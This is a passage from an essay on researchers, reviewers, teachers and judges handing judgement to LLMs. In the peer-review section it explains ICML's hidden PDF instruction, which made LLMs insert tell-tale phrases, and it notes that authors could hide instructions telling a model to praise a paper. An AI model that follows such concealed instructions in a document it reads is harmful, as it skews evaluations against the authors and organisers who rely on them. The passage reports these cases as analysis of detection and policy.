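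But if coding cannot be accurate, critics of AI cannot object that Copilot's themes overlapped little with the published ones. They can still object to invented quotations, which are false on anyone's view, to thin or predictable themes, and to studies sounding alike if that begins to happen. If researchers everywhere use the same few models to interpret interviews, and the models' interpretations tend to focus on faults in services where people see strained relationships, a whole field could drift towards one framing. The writing assistants that moved every essay in the same direction give some reason to take this risk seriously. Testing it would require comparing the range of interpretations that researchers reach with and without a model.

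### Starting from a machine's themes

In these comparisons, people and models worked separately, whereas a busy researcher is more likely to begin with the model's themes and revise them. She can change any of them, but the panel results in the study by Hill and colleagues hint that she may not. One panel member coded the transcript and a second reviewed that coding, disputing about 1 per cent of the decisions. Their kappa before discussion was 0.93, whereas the two people who started from an uncoded transcript reached only 0.25 and 0.42 against the panel's final version. The panel members had drawn up the codes together, which explains some of the difference. But reviewers may also tend to leave a box as they find it, whether ticked or blank.

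Extra or mistaken themes are also easier to fix than missing ones. A researcher who receives 27 themes can merge them, and if one seems wrong she can look up the passages behind it. If she receives three, she can't tell from them what is missing. Someone who had only the tool's excerpt from the Ugandan interview would have no reason to suspect that the next sentence was about suicide. To find omissions, the researcher has to do the work she had hoped to avoid and read the transcripts, just as the furniture shop's manager would have to read her letters.

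*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* shows a partial remedy. Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the interview responses, merged the codes into a draft list of 16, and proposed themes several times so that the researchers could choose between alternative structures. Having several versions makes it clear that none is the only possible reading. But choosing between proposed structures is a narrower task than deciding which ones to consider, and all the versions came from the same codes. A researcher would keep more freedom by coding a few interviews herself before looking at any output, as the trainee radiologist would by writing down her own reading first.

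Software influenced qualitative analysis long before chatbots. *Technological reflexivity in practice* (Wheeler, 2026) compares how ChatGPT and two established programs for organising and coding text, MAXQDA and NVivo, affect the analysis of the same survey answers. A program that makes it easy to count codes may encourage researchers to treat frequent codes as important. Unlike such a program, a chatbot also proposes what the codes should be.

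### What researchers have to disclose

Many health journals ask for, and some require, a checklist such as COREQ, the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research. Researchers use it to report how many people coded the data, how the themes arose, what software the team used and whether participants checked the findings. Some of these items are awkward to fill in when researchers use AI. De Paoli filled in the checklist and gave the number of coders as "1 hybrid artificial system". In 2025 a group published a plan for extending COREQ to language models. Some qualitative researchers object to such checklists altogether, because they reward following a procedure over choosing a method that suits the question.

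Data archives also set conditions. The UK Data Service allowed Jowsey's team to upload interviews to Copilot, which their university had approved and which kept the data closed, but refused Perplexity for security reasons. The Ugandan women's consent forms allowed later analysis of their anonymised interviews but did not mention AI. This satisfied the rules, though some of the women might have wanted to know that AI would be used.

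Hill and colleagues recommend that researchers check a model's quotations, report its error rates and document how they used its output in the final analysis. The study with Gemini disclosed the exact model, the prompts and the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the answers. These details help another team repeat the procedure. To judge who did the interpreting, a reader would also need to know whether anyone read the interviews before seeing the model's themes, and which of those themes the researchers rejected or rewrote.

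## Peer review and grading: rules that separate help from judgement

In peer review, experts assess a submitted paper and recommend whether to accept it. Readers of an interview study know who wrote it, but reviewers are usually anonymous, so authors have to trust the organisers to ensure that a competent person reads their work. Many reviewers now use LLMs, and some conferences have tried to allow this help while keeping the judgement with the reviewer. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote unusually detailed rules on this for its 2026 meeting.

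### Two policies for reviewers

ICML had two policies on using LLMs in peer review. Policy A banned them from every stage, except where they were built into tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and to polish a review, but not to judge or criticise the paper. The organisers published examples of allowed and prohibited uses.

| Allowed under Policy B | Not allowed under Policy B |
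|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions about the paper | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Asking about background concepts | Asking about strengths and weaknesses |
| Finding related work and overlaps with it | Asking for key points, an outline or questions for the authors |
| Polishing the final review | Having the LLM write the review |

Reviewers could upload a paper only to services that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it. ICML also suggested that reviewers first read the paper, asking the LLM about anything they do not follow, and then write their summary, verdict, three main reasons and questions for the authors without the LLM. They can then have the LLM polish the text, checking the result for embellishments and invented content.

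The ban on summaries is stricter than most offices' habits. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that past reviewers named summarising as their next most likely use of an LLM after the three that Policy B allows. The organisers barred it anyway to retain human assessment. This seems right, since summarising a paper involves deciding what its main contribution is.

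The organisers chose two policies because reviewers disagreed. Of 500 past reviewers surveyed, only 74 replied. About 40 per cent of them strongly preferred a ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred the permissive policy. With so few replies, chance alone could move the first figure by about 11 points either way. About half of those who replied would have required Policy A for their own papers.

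At the conference, authors could require Policy A or allow Policy B. Papers that required A went only to reviewers working under A, while papers that allowed B could go to reviewers under either policy. Each reviewer followed one policy for every paper they reviewed. Every author on a paper that required A had to be willing to review under A, so nobody could insist on LLM-free reviews for their own work while using an LLM to review other people's.

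ICML also planned to assign some reviewers to a policy at random, partly to check whether the two groups gave different scores and partly to compare outcomes. The organisers said they might publish the results, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The comparison can cover only reviewers willing to accept either policy, because the organisers gave Policy A to everyone who preferred it and to nobody who strongly preferred Policy B. Reviewers who would accept either may use LLMs differently from people who feel they cannot review without one.

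### Hidden phrases in the papers

In March 2026 the organisers announced that they had rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because of reviewers who had agreed to Policy A but used an LLM anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewers were caught.

The organisers drew up a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the LLM's answer would probably paste in the phrases too. The number of possible pairs is

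170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion,

so an innocent reviewer is very unlikely to use the right two. Even if her review contained ten phrases from the list, which make 45 pairs, the chance that the paper's own pair was among them would be about 1 in 320 million. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000. A person also looked at every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

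The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, of whom 398 were "reciprocal reviewers". A submission's authors must nominate a reciprocal reviewer from among themselves in return for having it reviewed. The 497 rejected papers were the reciprocal reviewers' submissions. (The first version of the post attributed the papers to all 506 people, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March.) The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

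The flagged reviews made up about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference, but this understates how common violations were. The organisers acted only on reviews under Policy A, so the rate among those reviews must have been higher. If they made up half of the total, it was about 2 per cent. The trick was also easy to avoid by rewording the LLM's text or describing the paper to the LLM without uploading it, and people knew about the trick for almost the whole review period. In the organisers' own tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time, but not always.

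The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of the reviews may have been good, but the reviewers had broken an explicit promise that authors who required Policy A had relied on. The penalty was still blunt, because it also fell on co-authors whose only mistake may have been nominating the reviewer.

### How much judgement, and whose sources

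Policy B sorts uses by what the reviewer asks for. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, summarises a classification from the journal *AI & Society* that uses two criteria. The first is how much judgement the user delegates to the LLM. The second, which Policy B lacks, is how much control she keeps over the knowledge the LLM draws on. Mühlhoff treats the prompt as a "delegation artifact", a record of how the user and the LLM have divided the work.

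The two questions are independent of each other, as a reviewer's requests show.

| | Reviewer supplies the material | LLM uses what it has learned or finds |
|---|---|---|
| Little judgement delegated | "Correct the grammar in my review" | "What is a minimum spanning tree?" |
| Much judgement delegated | "Does this paper meet these five criteria?" | "Is this paper important enough to accept?" |

Mühlhoff holds that using an LLM is ethically defensible only as tool use, which requires users to keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify their decisions and take responsibility for them. Without these conditions, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication", in which a person still holds the office and signs the decision but no longer does the part of the job that made her answerable for it.

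Mühlhoff applies this to automated grading in education and to contract termination in public administration. In both cases, the interface and the way an institution presents the tool can hide how much judgement people have delegated. An "approve" button, for instance, makes it look as if the decision has yet to be made, when the official may be about to accept one the LLM has in effect already made.

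### From a marking scheme to a mark

A history teacher might upload 30 essays with her marking scheme, which gives up to ten points for "a convincing argument", and ask an LLM to apply it. The scheme doesn't define what makes an argument convincing, so the LLM has to decide, although the task sounds like sorting by criteria she has set. It also relies on its training to judge whether a claim about the French Revolution is true, though she could have given it the textbook her class used. For one essay, it returns a mark of 14 out of 20, a paragraph of comments and an "Approve" button. She reads the comments, which are sensible, and clicks the button. The school calls this "grading assistance" because the teacher makes the final decision.

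A week later a student asks why his essay got 14 when his friend's got 16. If the teacher has read both essays, she can answer him or admit that the mark was wrong. If she has read only the comments, she can repeat them or ask the LLM for a longer justification, but she can't say whether she agrees. On Mühlhoff's account, she is close to abdication, even if 14 is a fair mark. She could repair much of the damage by reading the essays then, but that wouldn't help students who never complain.

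An official who asks an LLM which contracts her department can do without is in a similar position, except that the people who lose money may not know she used one. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the US government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers about cancelled grants, but a court took this defence to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected it.

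Studies of AI grading suggest how much work is left for the teacher. In *PyEvalAI* (2025), tutors in a numerical mathematics course checked an AI system's marks and comments on 277 submissions. They left both unchanged in 57.8 per cent of cases and changed the mark in about 34 per cent. The system is nearly two years old, so current ones would probably need less correction. But the tutors started from the system's marks, which may explain some of the agreement. The same may be true of the researcher who reviewed a colleague's coding.

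*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports on an AI system that graded thousands of calculus quiz answers from nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. The system marked most routine problems accurately, but it had trouble reading diagrams and crossed-out work and giving consistent partial credit to students who had tried different methods. Awarding partial credit takes more judgement than checking a final answer, because the grader has to decide how much a good idea is worth when the calculation fails.

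*PyEvalAI* and the Irvine study both present their systems as assistants to human markers, and *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) advises physics teachers to use AI in much the same way. The AI produces a first structured reading of a report, listing likely strengths and difficulties, and the teacher makes the final assessment. The guidance says that this does not transfer responsibility for the decision, which is true of formal responsibility. But the AI's reading may influence the teacher's, as the AI summaries influenced shoppers, unless she marks the report before seeing what the AI produced.

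Mühlhoff's demand for control over the underlying knowledge seems too strong as a general rule. The trainee doctor has no control over the X-ray system's training data, but the system's test results justify her in following it, and it would be odd to call that abdication. The demand is more plausible for grading a history essay, where the teacher has no comparable test results and has to give reasons from the essay itself.

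### Explanations that contain evaluations

Policy B seems to do well on Mühlhoff's first question because it leaves the verdict, and the main reasons for it, to the reviewer. It does worse on the second because it allows reviewers to have an LLM look for related work. If the LLM finds three earlier papers but misses a fourth that already proved the main theorem, the reviewer may praise the result as new. ICML's privacy conditions don't prevent this, since they only concern where the submission goes. Reviewers would keep more control if they also searched for earlier work themselves, or gave the LLM a list of papers to compare.

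The questions allowed in the first column of ICML's examples can also lead to some evaluation. A reviewer may ask why the authors assume that their data contain no errors, and a good answer to this clarifying question might be that the main proof needs the assumption, although real data seldom satisfy it. That last point is a weakness of the paper, quite possibly the most important one, and the reviewer can hardly forget it even though she did not ask for it. Similarly, she may ask whether the paper overlaps with earlier work and learn that it does so almost completely. A reviewer who asks for clarification of each section in turn will also end up with most of a summary.

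So a reviewer cannot always get an explanation without an evaluation. She can, however, avoid asking for a verdict and write down her own first impression before asking for explanations. ICML's suggested order protects her less, because the LLM helps her read before she has formed a view. But a reviewer who has misunderstood an equation will form a poor view, so she may need the explanation first. The rule still helps a conscientious reviewer know which part of the work is hers, but it is much less useful to an organiser trying to decide whether someone broke it.

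### Trying to police the line

Organisers could use the hidden phrases to enforce Policy A because it banned any use of an LLM. Under Policy B, a reviewer may upload the PDF to an LLM and have it polish her review, so the phrases might appear in a review that complied. To enforce Policy B, organisers would need a detector that can tell a polished review from one that an LLM wrote.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether such a detector exists. They had LLMs polish 3,499 human-written reviews from before ChatGPT, and also had LLMs write other reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. But it also labelled 3.1 per cent of the polished reviews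 as AI-written. The figure was 0.5 per cent for reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.3 per cent for those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reviewer's risk of a false accusation depended on which LLM she used.

Even if Pangram wrongly flags only three per cent of polished reviews, many of the reviews it flags may be permitted. Suppose 10,000 reviews were submitted under a rule like Policy B, and people wrote 9,500 of them and had them polished, while an LLM wrote the other 500. Pangram would flag about 490 of the LLM-written reviews and about 295 of the polished ones, so more than a third of the flagged reviews would have followed the rules.

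Polishing can also move from help into judgement. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs told to polish a review sometimes added new content. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper, set a word limit longer than the draft, or lacked an instruction to keep the content the same. Policy B allows reviewers to upload the paper, so a reviewer who polishes her review in the same chat has already given the LLM the paper. She may then send the authors a criticism that she never made. Mühlhoff's classification would catch this only if it were applied to the result as well as the prompt, because "polish my review" appears to delegate almost nothing.

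The researchers also had LLMs expand a reviewer's main points, which averaged 163 words, into reviews averaging 679. Pangram labelled 92.6 per cent of these as AI-written in the harder of two tests. The reviewer had made the main judgements, but an LLM had supplied most of the text, including details the reviewer may never have considered. If the submission's authors dispute one of those details, the reviewer has to defend something she did not think of.

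Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing, and that a complete ban is easier to enforce. One of them, Nihar Shah, helped develop the hidden-phrase method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, so he has experience of enforcing bans and some stake in them. But a ban is not easy to enforce with detectors, since Pangram classified about three-quarters of the polished reviews as purely human work.

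Other organisers have made different choices. One 2026 track at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, banned LLMs and AI agents from reviewing because authors share their papers in confidence and researchers have not yet settled on good practice. After complaints about poor reviews, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) instead required reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs and held them responsible for what they posted. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR used detectors only to pick out reviews for a person to check.

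ICML took a similar approach to Policy B. Its organisers admitted in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of the policy, and said they would trust reviewers to follow it, as they already trust them to keep papers confidential. They would punish invented content whoever or whatever had produced it. That penalty deals with careless reviews but does not stop reviewers from delegating their judgement, because a reviewer who has an LLM write a fluent and accurate assessment will never be noticed.

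### A good AI review or a careless human one

An author who spent a year on a paper might well prefer an LLM's review that finds a gap in a proof to two dismissive sentences from an expert who skimmed the abstract. If she wants to improve the paper, she can check the supposed gap herself. ICML (2026) offered authors this kind of help before the submission deadline, when a Google tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers. Only the authors saw the feedback, and they could ignore whatever they thought was wrong.

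Reviews also decide which papers get in, and authors cannot ignore those decisions. A paper usually has several reviewers, so the accuracy of one review is less important than how the reviews combine. Suppose for simplicity that every paper has a right decision, that three reviewers vote, and that their errors are independent. Two of the reviewers are right 70 per cent of the time. The third is careless and right 55 per cent of the time. The majority is then right with probability

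0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.55 ≈ 0.72.

If an LLM that is right 75 per cent of the time replaces the careless reviewer, the panel's accuracy rises to about 81 per cent. If all three reviewers paste in the same LLM's verdict, their errors are no longer independent and the panel's accuracy is only 75 per cent, though this is still better than with the careless reviewer. An organiser who cared only about accuracy might therefore want one openly labelled AI review for each paper, and would have good reason to stop the human reviewers from using the same model. The calculation assumes that each paper has a right decision, which is doubtful when reviewers disagree about a paper's importance rather than its errors.

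An LLM that makes the decision can also be manipulated. ICML's hidden instructions to include two harmless phrases worked on most models most of the time. An author could hide an instruction in the PDF to praise the paper. Models might well follow that instruction less often, but it cannot influence a person who reads the paper on a screen, where the text is invisible.

An AI review can also be worse than a careless one. An LLM can turn a reviewer's vague dislike into a page of plausible objections, each of which the authors have to answer, whereas two dismissive sentences are easy to recognise as careless. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* illustrates this danger. Its author reviewed under Policy B, received an award for it, and had a paper of their own hit by what they took to be a hostile review amplified by an LLM. They could not be certain, and this is one person's experience.

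Philosophers who deny AI systems authority because such systems cannot take responsibility would object even to an excellent AI review. The reviewers who broke Policy A can be faulted on simpler grounds, for misleading authors who had asked for reviews without LLMs. Disclosing LLM use would remove this objection but would not show how good the reviews are. NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment* is designed to give some evidence on that. Volunteer reviewers get LLM help with either minimal or more structured guidance, the researchers log what they ask the LLM, and the senior reviewers who assess the results do not know which condition produced them.

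### Asking authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has stopped trying to control how people use LLMs, and both authors and reviewers may use them for its 2027 meeting. The organisers were more worried about authors who submit AI-generated proofs they do not understand and then cannot answer basic questions at the conference. They also expected submissions to rise from about 800 to between 1,200 and 1,600, or more if they did nothing.

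Under STOC's call for papers, every listed author must be human and responsible for the submission, and nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly, disclose any substantial use of AI, and send a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work.

The STOC instructions require at least one author to be visible in the video and to present the paper. AI may help with slides and editing, but the explanation should reflect the authors' own understanding. The video cannot add a missing proof or correct an error. If the authors do not send a video, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn.

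This tests one of Mühlhoff's conditions directly, since someone who can explain why a proof works and what made it difficult can justify it, however much of it came from an LLM. The organisers also don't have to find out who wrote what, which the detectors failed to do. But a recording is a weak version of the test, because an author who presents well could read out a script that an LLM had written, and nobody would interrupt to ask what happens if an assumption fails. A ten-minute call with two unexpected questions would reveal more, though it would take far more organising.

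The organisers have also left it unclear how much the video counts. They say that reviewers still evaluate the paper and need not watch the video, yet a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct, machine-checked proof of an important theorem could be rejected because its author explains badly or is nervous on camera. STOC reasons that a conference is a place for people to learn from one another, and that a theorem contributes little to that if its author can't discuss it. This is a fair reason to give someone else the conference slot, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, and the author could still publish it in a journal.

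STOC's rules for reviewers are looser than ICML's Policy B. Reviewers may use an LLM to check whether a proof is correct, which ICML would probably count as asking about weaknesses. The authors must consent, and reviewers must disclose in each review how they used AI. The difference makes some sense because a reviewer can directly check an error that an LLM reports in a specific step of a proof, whereas a machine-learning paper often depends on whether its experiments are convincing. STOC still expects reviewers to use LLMs "to support, not replace, their judgment", but has no better way than ICML of finding out whether they do.

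A conference could give its reviewers the same test as STOC's authors. Someone senior might call one reviewer in fifty and ask her to explain her main criticism of a paper. A reviewer who had pasted in an LLM's verdict would struggle, but one who had used an LLM at every stage and understood the result would be able to answer. Students already test their teachers this way when they ask why an essay got 14.

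## Judges who ask a chatbot what a word means

Judges, unlike most peer reviewers, sign their decisions and publish their reasons, which often depend on what a word means. If a law or contract doesn't define a word, US judges usually start from its "ordinary meaning", the meaning an ordinary speaker of English would give it. This is meant to let people tell what a rule requires without learning a specialized vocabulary. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting at a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

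Judges rarely have such a poll, so they look in dictionaries. A dictionary is cheap and public, and its editors had no stake in the case. But it lists the senses a word can have, which often does not settle whether a borderline example falls under one of them. Judges can also choose the dictionary and definition that suit them, and they seldom explain the choice.

### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

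In 2024 a federal appeals court heard *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over an insurance policy that covered liability from landscaping. One question was whether landscaping included the allegedly negligent installation of an in-ground trampoline. The court decided the case on another point, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion about an experiment.

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) recounts how Newsom, on "a lark", had a clerk ask ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It answered that landscaping means altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths. Newsom then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes, and Newsom wrote that this fitted his own impression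 of how people use the word.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the same court considered the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if anyone "was physically restrained" during a robbery. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what the phrase ordinarily means, ten times each. The 30 answers differed in wording, but he found a common core of tangible force applied through bodily contact or with some device.

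That reading favours the robber, who never touched the cashier, but the court applied the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it. So the chatbots did not affect the outcome of either case. Newsom wrote only that they might help judges "triangulate" ordinary meaning alongside dictionaries and other tools.

### A dog in a hot car

In a third case, ChatGPT served a different purpose. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the highest local court in Washington, DC, reviewed the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a car for over an hour on a hot day. The majority overturned the conviction because the evidence did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that this would harm the dog. It relied on a 1970 case in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a dog outside in the cold.

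Judge Joshua Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows hot cars are dangerous for dogs, while the danger of cold weather is less clear. He asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog for an hour and twenty minutes in a car at 98 degrees Fahrenheit (37°C), with the windows slightly open, and it answered with an unequivocal yes. When he asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees (−4°C), its answers amounted to "it depends".

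Deahl acknowledged that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge. He treated an answer that supported a claim as some evidence that the claim was common knowledge, and an answer that didn't as much stronger evidence that it wasn't. This asymmetry makes sense because a chatbot can explain many things that hardly anyone knows.

The third opinion, a concurrence by Judge John Howard, dealt with AI in the courts more generally. He warned about privacy, bias and reliability but approved of his colleagues' use of the tool, because they had used it to think about the case without delegating the decision to it.

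### The case for asking

Newsom's main argument is that LLMs are likely to give useful predictions of how ordinary people use words, because they learn from a huge range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. They can also interpret a whole phrase such as "physically restrained", while dictionaries usually define each word separately and leave the judge to combine them. Newsom adds that a judge can publish the exact questions put to an LLM and its answers, while a judge who picks one dictionary definition out of several rarely says why.

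The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made a fuller case in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). They wanted courts to use LLMs as a cheap source of evidence about contracts, without giving them the final decision. They argued partly that judges' own readings are unreliable. People tend to assume that others read a text as they do, which psychologists call false consensus bias, and judges do this too. A judge who is sure what "landscaping" means may know only what it means to her. A survey would correct this, but most contract disputes are too small to justify the expense.

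One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples was a prenuptial agreement under which the length of the marriage depended on when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model called davinci-003 and looked at its probabilities for the next word of its answer. It gave "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent and "first" 0.68 per cent. They presented this as evidence of how an ordinary reader would understand the words, but warned against taking the numbers literally.

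### When small changes reverse the answer

Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that the method must overcome two problems. The "reliability gap" is that changes that shouldn't matter can alter the answer. The "epistemic gap" is that even a stable answer may measure something other than ordinary meaning. For example, a large, careful survey of people eating breakfast would give a stable estimate of what they think the sun's temperature is, but it would not be a good way to measure that temperature.

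To test reliability, they asked a version of GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions 1,000 times. They then did the same with a casual wording that began "whats landscaping mean?" The table shows how often the model said that installing the trampoline was landscaping.

| Percentage of answers | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's wording | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Casual wording | 6.6 | 42.4 | 51.0 |

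With Newsom's wording, "yes" was somewhat more common than "no". With the casual wording, "no" was more than six times as common as "yes". Neither wording is obviously correct, and the casual one is arguably closer to how an ordinary speaker would ask. Chatbots adapt to the style of the person using them, which is helpful in most conversations but a drawback when a judge uses one to measure what a word means.

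The model's first answer also influenced its second, even through wording that had no bearing on the question about trampolines. If its definition of landscaping included the words "ordinary meaning", the ratio of yes to no answers fell by about 30 per cent. If it introduced its examples with "such as", instead of "including" or "for example", the ratio rose by about a third.

The large share of answers in the last column also matters because courts generally read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, so an answer of "it could go either way" can decide a case. A judge who asks only once and happens to get a clear yes may miss the ambiguity.

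The prenuptial agreement raised similar problems. By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the test, OpenAI had withdrawn davinci-003. In its recommended replacement, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the model's own sentence began. In "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely, but in "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely.

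They then turned the question into multiple choice and swapped the order of the options.

| Model's choice (probability) | "First" listed first | "Second" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First (91%) | Second (91%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | First (96%) | Second (94%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Second (90%) | Second (100%) |

GPT-3.5 and Sonnet picked whichever option came first, so the researchers could learn nothing about the contract from their agreement. Opus, the largest Claude model of that generation, gave the same substantive answer in either order, which weakens the criticism a little because it suggests that better models may be less easily swayed. But GPT-4 Turbo, which also seemed less sensitive to order, was sensitive to names. It immediately chose the second date 49 per cent of the time when Mark filed for divorce and Jennie had to pay, and 18 per cent of the time when they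 swapped roles.

In a study first released in 2025, Purushothama and colleagues tested reliability on a larger scale. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies, each ending with a question about whether the policy covered someone's loss. They asked 15 models each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some offered two options in either order, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

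Across 15 models and 138 scenarios, a model gave the same judgement in all nine versions in only nine of 2,070 cases. Three models each gave the same answer to every scenario when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they could hardly have been responding to the details.

The figure of nine is harsher than it looks, because one version asked whether the model *disagreed* that someone was *not* covered, a wording that also confuses people. GPT-4 gave the same judgement in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the models were unanimous only about a third of the time. A lawyer who wanted a particular answer could try different wordings until one produced it.

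### What a stable answer measures

Apart from GPT-4, the Georgetown study used models with little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. They came from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, along with the much older GPT-2. The researchers chose them because Newsom had argued that reading vast amounts of text should be enough to make a model a good guide to usage. The results count against that argument but are weaker evidence about the chatbots judges use now.

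Petersen and others tested GPT-5 in a follow-up. Purushothama and colleagues report that, with its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not match people's closely. Newer models may therefore give more consistent answers that are still weak evidence of how people understand a word.

Repeating a question to one model, as Newsom did in *Deleon*, helps only with reliability, because it is more like asking one person repeatedly than like asking many people. Suppose that 60 per cent of English speakers would call the trampoline landscaping and 40 per cent would not. A model that always gave the majority view would answer yes every time, and a judge might conclude that the meaning was clear.

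To find out whether a chatbot's answers match ordinary meaning, researchers have to compare them with what ordinary people say. *Asking GPT for Ordinary Meaning* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with an earlier survey of 2,800 people about terms in statutes. As Grimmelmann and colleagues point out, three of the four ways of asking the model produced results that differed significantly from the survey.

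Purushothama and colleagues had answers from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4 did best, but only when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered, and correctly predicted the majority's view in 83 per cent of scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61 per cent. The 83 per cent figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the minimum probability that counted as a yes.

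One of the mistakes concerned a sculptor who filled her bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her insurance policy covered "escape of water" from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people did.

The researchers argue that an interpretive tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. Whether it does depends on how often judges are wrong. They mention a study by Eric Martínez that compared GPT-4 with lay people, lawyers and judges on disputes from real cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority in 78 per cent of the disputes, and Martínez concluded that LLMs can track lay opinion at least as well as the courts. If so, a judge who ignores the chatbot and relies on her own sense of a word is not making the safer choice.

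The judge would gain most from a chatbot whose mistakes differed from her own, for the same reason that the trainee radiologist benefits from independent errors. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would differ. It put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take, to 26 models. It also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions. The models' answers were mostly within the range of the human ones but varied less. They tended to be more favourable to government and companies, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people.

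Those groups are also overrepresented among federal judges, so a judge and her chatbot may misjudge ordinary opinion in the same direction. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research. Reasonableness is also a different question from word meaning, and earlier work was more encouraging. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel found that models judging whether someone had been careless gave more weight to what other people normally do than to economic efficiency, as lay people had in an earlier experiment. Law schools often teach the economic view, so a model may sometimes be closer to lay opinion than a legally trained judge is.

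### A test with a right answer

Grimmelmann and colleagues argued that no experiment could show whether an LLM had interpreted a legal text correctly, because nobody can independently know the right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, respond with a test that has a known answer. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document and a situation in which the term would matter.

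Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did slightly better, and experienced lawyers reached 59 per cent. The LLMs were right 88 per cent of the time. When Arbel and Hoffman changed other terms in a contract, the models' predictions moved in the direction the changes implied. This suggests that the models were not relying only on what contracts usually contain, although the researchers attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to such expectations. Where the parties had chosen something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, still ahead of every group of people.

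This is good evidence that LLMs can infer what people agreed from what they wrote, and it closes much of the epistemic gap for that task. But the parties had agreed on the hidden terms. Many contracts are silent on a point because the parties could not agree about it, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that in those cases there is no shared intention to recover. Someone reading only the contract may not know whether the parties settled an unstated point or failed to agree on it.

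The test also doesn't show what "landscaping" means to ordinary speakers. The parties to a contract either wrote a term or didn't, while ordinary meaning depends on how a whole population understands a word. A survey is still the better benchmark for that question, at least for a recent text. With an old statute, judges often want to know how people understood a word when the statute was passed, and nobody can poll those people now.

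### What the judge hands over

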